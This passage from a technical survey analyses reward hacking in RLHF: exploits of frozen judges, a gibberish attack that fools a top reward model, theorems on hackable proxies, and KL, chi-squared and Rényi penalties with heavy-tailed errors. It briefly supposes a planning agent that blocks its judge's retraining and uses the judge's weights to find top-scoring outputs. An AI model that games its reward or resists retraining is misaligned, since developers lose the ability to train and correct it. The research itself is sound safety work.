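If developers freeze the judge, an exploit can appear in every sample without anyone correcting it. Only the KL penalty or early stopping then limits the damage. The Atari agent that Leike and colleagues describe failed under these conditions, as did the first-round policies of Wolf and colleagues. Greenblatt called a long training run without new human labels probably hopeless unless developers constrain the policy very strongly, but he thought they could easily avoid such a run by collecting labels.

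Collecting labels does not help when people cannot tell good work from bad. The exploit still appears in the data, but the labelers approve it, and retraining makes the judge reward it more reliably. Gleave considered this perhaps the most interesting point of disagreement, because developers use scalable oversight for work that is too complex for people to evaluate.

A model can do the checking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a separate language model to read the policy's responses during training, look for signs of hacking, and describe each pattern it finds. A judge then checks new responses against these descriptions and penalizes matches. The system drops a penalty once the policy stops triggering it. This keeps the list short, but an old exploit could return and go unpenalized until the language model detects it again. The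 system also cannot penalize an exploit that the language model fails to recognize. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other without any outside check may settle on the same shortcuts.

Gleave also suggested that a judge could imitate a careful person by answering "I don't know" when a response is too hard to assess. Developers could then send only those cases to a slower oversight procedure such as debate. The judge would have to recognize that something was wrong, but it would not have to score every exploit correctly. Gleave thought this was plausibly a fair bit easier than full robustness, though detecting adversarial examples was also far from solved.

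## The view that norm bounds understate the attack

Other researchers think the comparison with adversarial examples makes policy optimization look milder than it is. A norm-bounded attacker has to stay close to an input someone else supplied, while a policy writes its whole response. A judge could therefore resist every small perturbation and still fail on much of what a policy can submit.

### What an attacker may submit

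This criticism began within research on adversarial examples. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed defenses that their inventors had presented as security measures. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a random input from the data and may change it by at most $\varepsilon$. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found none. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of altering it imperceptibly.

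They proposed five classes of attacker, which differ in whether the attacker must start from a given input and in what the finished input must look like.

| Class | Starting point | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A random input from the data | People cannot tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A random input from the data | The content survives, however visible the changes | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade copyright detection |
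| Non-suspicious input | The attacker's choice | It looks or sounds real to a person | An advertisement that secretly commands a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker's choice | It carries a certain payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A policy receives a prompt but no response to alter, so neither perturbation class describes it. If only a frozen judge evaluates its responses, the policy is an unconstrained attacker, although a KL penalty discourages unusual responses. If people also read samples and would stop the run when they saw nonsense, an exploit has to look like a real answer, which makes the policy a non-suspicious attacker. A developer who requires the model to be useful adds something like a content constraint.

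In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an unconstrained attacker against a judge that ranked first on a public benchmark. Before the judge scored a response, a fixed random permutation swapped its tokens (words and word fragments) for others, which turned ordinary text into gibberish. The attacking model learned only from the judge's scores. After training, its gibberish averaged 43.8 points, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers, and all 800 test responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. One high-scoring response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule".

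Robustness to small perturbations may not help against attackers who are even slightly less constrained. Gilmer and colleagues tested a defense that Mądry and colleagues had built for images of handwritten digits, and that nobody had broken within its own norm bound. They left each digit intact and changed only the background, with no limit on the size of the change. This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, typically needed six tries to cause an error.

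The simplest attacker in their paper submits unmodified, ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Best-of-$n$ sampling is similar, because it draws ordinary responses and favors any that the judge overrates. A judge subject to the "robustness tax" would make more errors on ordinary responses, so it might become easier to exploit through sampling. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the others about how much such errors matter. In his view, the number of errors usually matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them.

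*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest without a norm bound. Defenders submit a classifier that labels pictures as birds or bicycles. Attackers can inspect the classifier fully and may submit any picture that clearly shows one or the other. A single confident mistake breaks the defense, and a defense must remain unbroken for 90 days to win the main prize. The classifier may abstain on any attack, but it must reach 80% accuracy on a set of ordinary pictures. Gleave similarly suggests that a judge could answer "I don't know".

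### Why a judge has no perturbation set

Brown and colleagues needed people to look at every attack in their contest, and planned to limit each team to ten a day. In ordinary robustness research, the norm bound makes human review unnecessary. Every picture within $\varepsilon$ of a labeled photograph keeps its label, so a computer can check an attack.

A judge would need a set $S(x,y)$ of altered responses that all have the same true quality $q$ as the original response $y$:

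$$q(x,y') = q(x,y) \quad\text{for every } y' \in S(x,y).$$

The first difficulty is that a policy's response usually has no original from which to measure a perturbation. A request for a story about a girl and her dog has many good answers that share few words, and a new story is not an altered version of any of them.

Even where an original exists, the amount of change is a poor guide to quality. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, give a correct 24-word sentence on how Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes it false, yet a judge scored the two versions 4.48 and 4.47. Any limit that allows a one-word change would also allow the false sentence.

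Large changes can also leave an answer correct. Liu and colleagues prepared factual answers in several styles, from concise (averaging 40 tokens) to detailed and formatted (averaging 423). A limit tight enough to exclude the false sentence about the cat would exclude nearly all of these rewrites. Judges need to handle such rewrites because style misleads them. Even leading judges preferred the correct answer only 46.6% of the time when the wrong one had the more elaborate style.

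The label also has to remain correct after the attacker edits the response. Tamber and colleagues, for example, edit rejected responses until the judge prefers them. If annotators rejected an answer because of a wrong date and an edit corrects the date, the judge would be right to raise its score. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) handles this by requiring the edited response to stay close in meaning to the original. The label is then more likely to remain correct, but the test is restricted to near-paraphrases.

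The only set certain to satisfy the equation contains every response with the same true quality as the original. Finding that set requires knowing $q$, which developers built the judge to estimate. Gilmer and colleagues found a similar circularity with images, where some of the best measures of whether two pictures have the same content are themselves neural networks.

Attacks on chatbots avoid part of this problem. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare image attacks with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful text. Image researchers needed a bound because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog also changes the correct label, so it isn't an interesting attack. A model should never produce harmful text, whatever the prompt, so researchers usually let jailbreakers write anything. A judge faces both difficulties, because a policy can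 write anything and the correct score depends on what it writes.

Researchers can still test judges without a perturbation set if they have another way to recognize a bad response. Bukharin and colleagues look for responses on which two judges disagree, and Zhang and colleagues use obvious gibberish. Both methods find real failures, but neither measures robust accuracy, because neither defines the full set of inputs a judge should withstand.

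### Accuracy over the whole input space

Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, argues that a judge has to generalize over all possible inputs, which is much harder than resisting small changes to familiar ones. Jenner assumes that developers have perfect feedback but find it impractical to use at every training step, so they train a judge on samples of it and keep updating the judge while the policy learns.

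Developers can label only a tiny share of possible responses, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ responses of just 20 tokens. Many functions fit the labels equally well, and most of these would give some strange input a higher score than any good response. Training favors some functions over others, which helps, but it may not help enough. Jenner compares this to an image that researchers optimized to get the highest possible "dog" score from a classifier, but that did not look like a dog.

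Norm-bounded robustness requires a judge to be right near each example in the data. Jenner's requirement concerns the response that the judge rates highest:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y\, r(x,y), \qquad q(x,y^*) \text{ must be high.}$$

The maximum is taken over all responses, so a single overrated one can spoil the result. Jenner allows that a judge might be good enough that the outcomes it scores highest are close to what people want, even if they are not the best possible.

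The argument applies most strongly to agents that plan. Greenblatt's case for fresh labels assumes that a policy produces an exploit before training can reinforce it. A planning agent can discover an exploit by reasoning, without trying it first, and the first attempt could be a catastrophe. The agent may also foresee that people will retrain the judge. If the current judge would give the results of retraining a low score, the agent has a reason to prevent it. In Jenner's most extreme example, the agent gains access to the judge's weights and uses gradient descent to find the situations that score highest. Standard attacks on image classifiers use the same method, but with a norm bound.

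Jenner's best guess is that this is a serious problem for planning agents, but he is much less sure about systems that do not plan. He also thinks more capable judges might be robust enough without special effort. One possible remedy is to penalize any outcome unlike those seen before. Like Gleave's "I don't know", this requires only recognizing that something is strange, but it would also discourage new outcomes that people would welcome.

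### A theorem on safe proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is completely safe to optimize one reward function in place of another. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the average total score of policy $\pi$ under the judge, and $J_q(\pi)$ its average true quality. They call the pair hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

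$$J_r(\pi') > J_r(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_q(\pi') < J_q(\pi).$$

The judge then scores $\pi'$ higher than $\pi$, even though $\pi'$ is worse. The theorem states that if the set of policies contains an open set, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is constant over the policies or both rank all the policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.

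The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, with every state reachable, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Language models can fit this description if the state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and responses have a maximum length. An open set contains some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. Such a set can be tiny, so the result still applies when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

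A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function has one direction in which its average rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises one average and lowers the other. An open set of policies always has room for such a step.

The earlier example with three responses shows how strict this is. Suppose developers correct the judge so that it scores the exploit 0.5 instead of 5. The judge now ranks all three responses correctly, with the good answer at 2 and the adequate one at 1. But if the reference policy takes 8 percentage points of probability from the adequate answer and gives 3 to the good answer and 5 to the exploit, the average score rises by 0.005 while average true quality falls by 0.02, so the pair is still hackable. To be safe in this sense, the judge would have to get the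 relative size of every gap between responses right, as well as their order.

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that any true reward has some proxy that is safe on the set and is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that this proof needs to exclude a degenerate case. Neither result implies that a judge trained on human preferences would be one of these safe proxies.

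The 2026 paper also extends the main theorem to agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world, as Jenner's do. Even with a perfect reward function, such an agent can prefer a plan that is worse in reality, and the possible damage grows with how far ahead it plans. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the agent's predicted probabilities for the next state are off by at most 0.1%. If one plan scores higher in the agent's model and the other scores higher in reality, the paper's formula guarantees that, with an effective horizon of 10 steps, the two margins cannot both exceed 0.09 points out of a possible 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, the limit is 9 points out of a possible 100.

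### Real policies are more restricted

The theorem requires the set of available policies to contain an open set, and this does not strictly hold for actual language models. A network with billions of parameters can represent only a small part of the space of possible policies, because the number of probabilities a policy could set independently is vastly larger than the number of parameters. The theorem therefore does not settle whether such a network can hack a given judge. Skalse and colleagues give one example of an infinite policy set without an open subset that permits a safe proxy, and another that rules out the proxy they tried.

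A hackable pair also need not lead to hacking. In the example with the corrected judge, policy optimization would never make the harmful step, because the exploit has the lowest score. As the KL penalty weakens from $\beta = 1$ to $\beta = 0.5$, average true quality rises from 1.64 to 1.83. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition counts a judge as hackable even if its only fault is to underrate some brilliant behavior that training would never discover. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

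Later researchers have therefore looked for weaker definitions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the original requirement "clearly too restrictive" and defines hacking in terms of proxies that correlate with the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the original definition to only two policies, the reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired reward. The definition then tests whether optimization made the policy worse than it was at the start, which is closer to what a developer wants to know.

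The gibberish attack also required changes that ordinary policy training doesn't include. Zhang and colleagues removed the KL penalty and added the permutation because a language model otherwise writes natural language. Random tokens averaged −3.4 points, so strange text alone does not fool this judge. The attacking model had to find particular patterns, and before training, only about 1% of its permuted responses beat GPT-5's answers.

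Ordinary training can be slow to find even planted weaknesses. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained coding models with many variations of reinforcement learning, using an insecure automatic checker to assign rewards. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the insecure checker's scores and a secure checker's scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward.

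But a policy can defeat a judge without using the whole input space. In the tests by Tiwari and colleagues, Qwen-7B resisted optimized token strings but still rewarded a policy for saying almost nothing.

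## Distance from an input and probability under a reference policy

A norm bound and a KL penalty both keep an attack close to ordinary data, but measure closeness differently. The norm bound limits how far each input moves. KL divergence compares how often the policy and the reference policy produce each response, regardless of how much the responses resemble each other. Some attacks that are impossible under one limit therefore fall easily within the other.

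### Two neighborhoods of a distribution

A norm-bounded attacker changes inputs one at a time, but the attack can also be described as a change to a whole distribution, which makes it easier to compare with policy optimization. Suppose $P$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs and the attacker replaces it with another distribution $Q$. The infinity-Wasserstein distance $W_\infty(Q,P)$ is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which one can turn $P$ into $Q$ by moving every input no further than $\varepsilon$. Under mild conditions on the loss $L$ and the space of inputs, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that

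$$\sup_{Q:\;W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[L(z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|z'-z\|\le\varepsilon}L(z')\Big].$$

The left side is the loss when an attacker chooses the worst distribution in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the data. It equals the right side, which is the average loss when an attacker perturbs each input separately. Adversarial training minimizes this average loss.

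A limit on KL divergence also defines a ball, around the reference policy. A norm-bounded attacker can use inputs that are unlikely to occur in the data. For example, a camera was unlikely to take the altered panda picture, but the picture lay well inside the norm ball because no pixel had changed much. A policy within the KL limit, however, cannot give any probability to a response that the reference policy never produces, because the divergence would then be infinite.

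A policy can move probability between responses that have nothing in common. Replacing long essays with a one-word answer makes the policy diverge no more from the reference policy than replacing them with close paraphrases does, if the reference policy produces the one-word answer as often as the paraphrases.

The norm ball and the KL ball also treat rare events differently. Moving even one input in a million too far violates the norm bound. But producing a bizarre output once in a million samples barely increases a policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, even if the reference policy would produce that output only once in a trillion samples.

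In practice, a language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, unless its developers cut off unlikely tokens during sampling. The KL limit therefore rules out few responses completely, but it restricts how much probability the optimized policy can give to responses that are unlikely under the reference policy.

### The price of an exploit

Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit with probability $p$, and the trained policy produces it with probability $\alpha$. The exploit may cover many responses, such as all those that repeat the prompt. The cheapest way to reach $\alpha$ is to multiply the probability of each of these responses by the same factor, $\alpha/p$, and to scale down all the others equally. The KL divergence is then

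$$D = \alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}.$$

If the policy always produces the exploit, then $\alpha = 1$, the second term is zero, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is $\log(1/p)$. The exploit in the earlier example has $p = 0.001$, so the divergence is 6.9 nats if the policy produces it every time and 2.8 nats if the policy produces it half the time.

| Share of the policy's responses | Exploit with p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in a billion |
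|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 nats | 0.08 nats | 0.15 nats |
| 10% | 0.37 | 1.06 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |

Rarity protects a judge only weakly, because a policy has to move only 6.9 nats further from the reference to produce an exploit that is a thousand times rarer. Wolf and colleagues let their policies drift by more than 200 nats, many times what any exploit in the table requires.

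Multiplying the divergence from the reference policy by $\beta$ gives the penalty in points of score. For a policy that always repeats the prompt, the penalty is 6.9 points at $\beta = 1$ and 3.5 points at $\beta = 0.5$. This policy raises the judge's score by 3.6 points over the reference policy's average, so the gain exceeds the penalty only at $\beta = 0.5$. The optimal policy does even better by mixing the exploit with good answers.

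The KL penalty does not depend directly on the length of the response. KL divergence adds up over tokens, so if an exploit depends on one unlikely opening word and continues as the reference policy would after that word, only the opening adds to the divergence. Gibberish adds to it at nearly every token. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for strings of up to 133 tokens that a judge would overrate. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model Llama 2, or roughly 10 nats per token. A KL penalty is therefore a much better defense against gibberish than against exploits written in fluent text.

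Training usually penalizes the average drift over all prompts, so a policy can drift far on a few prompts if it stays close to the reference on the rest. An average drift of 0.07 nats per prompt is enough to produce an exploit every time on 1% of prompts, even if the exploit has a one-in-a-thousand probability under the reference policy, provided the policy doesn't drift on the other prompts. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in its theory by limiting the drift on each prompt separately.

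A norm bound has no such loophole because it limits how far each input can move. A bound on only the average distance would have the same loophole. For convex losses with limited slope, Kuhn and colleagues get arbitrarily close to the worst case by leaving nearly all inputs in place and moving an ever smaller share of them ever further.

### A bound for light-tailed errors

Let $e = r - q$ again be the judge's error, and let $\mu$ be its average under the reference policy. How far another policy can raise the average error above $\mu$ depends on how common large errors are among the reference policy's responses. We can't determine this from how far a policy must move from the reference policy to produce one known exploit.

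The simplest case is a sub-Gaussian error, for which some number $\sigma^2$ satisfies

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{t(e-\mu)}\big] \le \frac{\sigma^2t^2}{2}\quad\text{for every } t,$$

where the first $e$ inside the brackets is the base of natural logarithms. Large errors are then about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer. The number $\sigma^2$ is called a variance proxy. For a normal distribution it can equal the variance, and it can never be smaller.

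The bound follows from an inequality of Donsker and Varadhan. For any function $f$ of the response and any policy $\pi$ at KL divergence $D$ from the reference policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] \le D + \log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(f)\big].$$

Setting $f = t(e-\mu)$ for a positive $t$ and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\mu \;\le\; \frac{D}{t}+\frac{\sigma^2t}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2D}/\sigma$, where

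$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\mu \;\le\; \sqrt{2\sigma^2D}.$$

This bound holds for every policy within $D$ nats, including one trained purely to find errors. Quadrupling the drift doubles the maximum possible rise in average error. The bound also helps developers tell real progress from hacking. For example, if $\sigma = 1$ and the policy has drifted 2 nats, the average error can have risen by at most 2 points. If the judge's score has risen by 3 points, true quality has therefore risen by at least 1.

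The $\sigma^2$ in the formula must be a valid variance proxy, which can be much larger than the variance. In the three-response example, the judge makes an error of 5 points once in a thousand samples and no error otherwise. A drift of 6.9 nats is enough to produce the exploit every time, so it can raise the average error by almost 5 points. Using the variance, 0.025, in the formula would give a limit of only 0.6 points. The smallest valid variance proxy is 1.8, about 72 times the variance, and it makes the bound almost exact. Developers could easily miss the problem, since 1,000 samples from the reference policy have a 37% chance of containing no exploit, in which case the measured variance would be zero.

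*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same reasoning to the judge's score. If the scores of the reference policy's responses are sub-Gaussian, no training algorithm can raise the average score faster than the square root of the drift. If the scores have somewhat heavier tails, the limit can grow in proportion to the drift.

For the optimal policy the gain has an exact formula, which *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) expresses through KL divergence in both directions. One can read it off the optimal policy given earlier, which implies that $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Averaging this under each policy and subtracting gives

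$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \beta\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big].$$

If the scores are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and the gain is exactly $\sqrt{2\sigma^2D}$, so the square-root bound is the best possible in this case.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. The average of $\exp(te)$ is then infinite for every positive $t$, so the argument above gives no bound. Kwa and colleagues show that no bound exists in this case, because a policy can achieve any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy.

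They construct such a policy by picking a high threshold $t$ and raising the total probability of all responses above it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Each of these responses adds more than $t$ points, so together they raise the average by about $c$ or more. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c}{t\,\Pr_{\mathrm{ref}}(e>t)}.$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the whole expression goes to zero as $t$ increases. To illustrate, suppose that the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for any $t$ above 1, and let $c = 10$:

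| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, reference policy | Chance of exceeding it, new policy | Rise in average error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.8 | 1.06 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.02 nats |

In the last row, 99.9% of responses are the same as before, so true quality is about the same unless the rare responses are extraordinarily good or bad. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. The errors in the example have a variance of only 0.75, so finite variance is not enough to make a KL limit effective.

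Less extreme tails can cause the same problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues consider errors that exceed $t$ with probability $\exp(-t^\theta)$, where $\theta$ is below 1. Suppose a policy draws $n$ responses, returns the one with the largest error with probability proportional to $1/\log n$, and otherwise returns one at random. As $n$ grows, the drift stays bounded while the average error grows without limit.

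These results establish that such policies exist, but training may not find them. When the scores are heavy-tailed, a penalty with a fixed $\beta$ has no optimal policy because $Z(x)$ is infinite, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty both score and drift will probably keep growing, in which case true quality might grow as well. They are more worried about training that holds the drift at a target value. A policy already at the target can still raise its score by making its hacks more extreme, and it can keep the drift from rising by hacking less often or by letting the quality of its other responses fall. They argue that this loss of quality matters less once the average score is very high.

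### Are judges' errors heavy-tailed?

A judge with a limited input length can read only finitely many responses, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. They could still look heavy-tailed over the range a policy can reach. Kwa and colleagues tested for this on two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They measured scores rather than errors, which are harder to observe, and argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors.

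Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts by Llama 2. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama 2's texts were approximately normally distributed. An outlier made Starling's scores on random tokens harder to interpret, but a standard estimate of how slowly the tail shrinks was consistent with a light tail.

Sampling reveals little about extremely rare responses, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings. A policy that used their best string 1% of the time would diverge from Llama 2 by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, a policy with the same divergence could instead gain about five standard deviations by making ordinary high-scoring responses more common. The search covered only a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so it cannot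 rule out better strings. Zhang, Huo and colleagues found high-scoring nonsense in their gibberish attack on a different judge, but they did not use a KL penalty.

Light tails do not guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality grows without bound as developers weaken the penalty, provided that error and true quality are independent and light-tailed and that quality has no upper limit. But real policies hack judges whose scores look light-tailed, and the researchers suspect that the independence assumption fails.

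They give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution and the judge makes errors only on middling responses, those with quality between −1 and 1. These errors average zero at every level of quality and have a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling responses with large positive errors, because those are more common than responses that are truly that good. Selecting for higher and higher scores therefore cannot raise average quality above about 1.

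Bounding the judge's scores would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but it can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

Best-of-$n$ sampling is safer in this respect. It depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching the highest ones doesn't change which responses it selects. It also multiplies the probability of any response by at most $n$, whereas the policy in the last row of the table multiplies the probability of some responses by a billion. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that with tails like $\exp(-t^\theta)$, the average score grows no faster than about $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$.

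### Making rare responses more expensive

Other measures of drift can close the gap. Chi-squared divergence averages the squared change in relative probability:

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

A policy that always produces an exploit with reference probability $p$ has a chi-squared divergence of $1/p-1$ from the reference policy, so the divergence rises roughly in proportion to the exploit's rarity. It is 999 for $p = 0.001$ and almost a million for a one-in-a-million exploit. In the table of heavy-tailed errors, KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.02 as the threshold rises, while chi-squared divergence grows from about 10,000 to about a million.

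Kuhn and colleagues give an inequality that makes this useful. Applied to the judge's error, it states that

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e]\big)^2 \;\le\; \chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\cdot\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(e).$$

A finite variance is now enough, no matter how heavy the tail is. A policy needs a chi-squared divergence of at least 300 to raise the average error by 15 points, as in the table.

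*Correlated Proxies* turns a similar inequality into a guarantee about true quality. Suppose that the judge's scores and true quality have correlation $\rho$ on the reference policy's responses, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_q$. Writing $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_q$ for the changes in average score and average quality from the reference policy to $\pi$, the theorem for single responses is

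$$\frac{\Delta_q}{\sigma_q} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_r}{\sigma_r}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right).$$

In the three-response example, the theorem's bound is close to the actual change in true quality. The judge's correlation with true quality is 0.95, which would look excellent in an evaluation. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy has a chi-squared divergence of 1.2, and the theorem guarantees that true quality rises by at least 0.18 points. It rises by 0.19. At $\beta = 0.5$ the chi-squared divergence is 208, and the theorem allows true quality to fall by as much as 0.41. It falls by 0.40. KL divergence is a weaker warning sign because it rises only from 0.20 to 2.68.

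The experiments show a smaller advantage for chi-squared. In the RLHF test in *Correlated Proxies*, a larger reward model stood in for true quality. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. With the best setting for each penalty, training scored 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared, so most of the benefit came from using either penalty. The 0.13 difference between them is smaller than the standard deviation between KL runs, 0.27, although the chi-squared runs were more consistent.

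The same paper finds larger differences for agents that act over many steps. A simulated insulin controller that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step stays close to that policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore recommends limiting changes in the states the agent reaches as well as in its actions. For a chatbot that writes one response to a prompt, the two limits are equivalent.

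Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) similarly show, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization when training on a fixed set of preference data. They add a chi-squared penalty by changing one line of direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate judge. Their guarantee requires the data to cover the responses of the policy one hopes to match, but not those of every possible policy.

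Rényi divergence of order 2, a related measure, equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$, so it is on the same scale as KL divergence. Both equal $\log(1/p)$ for a policy that always produces an exploit with probability $p$ under the reference policy. They differ when a policy uses a very rare exploit only occasionally. If a policy produces a response 0.1% of the time that has a one-in-a-trillion probability under the reference policy, the KL divergence is 0.02 nats and the Rényi divergence is 13.8. Under a limit on the order 2 divergence, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows linearly with its score above some threshold, rather than exponentially as under a KL limit.

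Zhang, Li and colleagues tested Rényi penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of the judge's scores to the power of 6, 8 or 10, which preserves the order of the responses. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger judge rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it mostly rose and leveled off. They found the same pattern when they repeated the gibberish attack with each penalty and checked the results with another reward model.

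Some of this improvement may come from stronger penalties. Every penalty used $\beta = 1$, and Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence, so the Rényi penalties were at least as large as the KL penalty for the same policy. Comparing them with KL penalties at a range of $\beta$ values would show how much the choice of divergence matters.

### A perturbation set made of scores

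A KL penalty implicitly defines a set of perturbations to a judge's scores. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that training with the penalty is equivalent to training against an imaginary opponent who changes the scores but not the responses. This set differs from a set of perturbations to responses, which the previous view held a judge doesn't naturally have, because nobody can list the changes that preserve a response's true quality.

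The opponent sees the policy and subtracts an amount $\Delta(y)$ from the score of each response $y$, where a negative amount raises the score. For a single prompt, the penalized objective equals the average score after the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \min_{\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\Delta],\qquad\text{where}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(\Delta/\beta)\big]\le 1.$$

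This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality again, with $f = \Delta/\beta$. The constraint makes the logarithm zero or negative, so the average change under the policy cannot exceed $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. The opponent reaches that limit by choosing

$$\Delta(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which lowers the scores of responses that training has made more common and raises the others.

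In the three-response example at $\beta = 1$, the opponent of the optimal policy subtracts 3.45 points from the exploit and 0.45 from the good answer, and adds 0.55 to the adequate answer. All three then score 1.55, so the policy cannot gain by favoring any of them. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the responses an optimal policy uses always have equal scores after the opponent's changes. They also show that a weaker penalty protects against a smaller set of changes, which corrects an impression from earlier work that stronger regularization might reduce robustness.

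A perturbation set for images allows the same size of change to every input, but here the allowed change depends on the response's probability under the reference policy. The opponent can lower the score of a response with reference probability $p$ by at most $\beta\log(1/p)$, which equals the penalty for the exploit described earlier. The opponent must also offset every cut by raising scores elsewhere, because the average of $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$ under the reference policy, where $\Delta$ is the cut to a response's score, cannot exceed 1.

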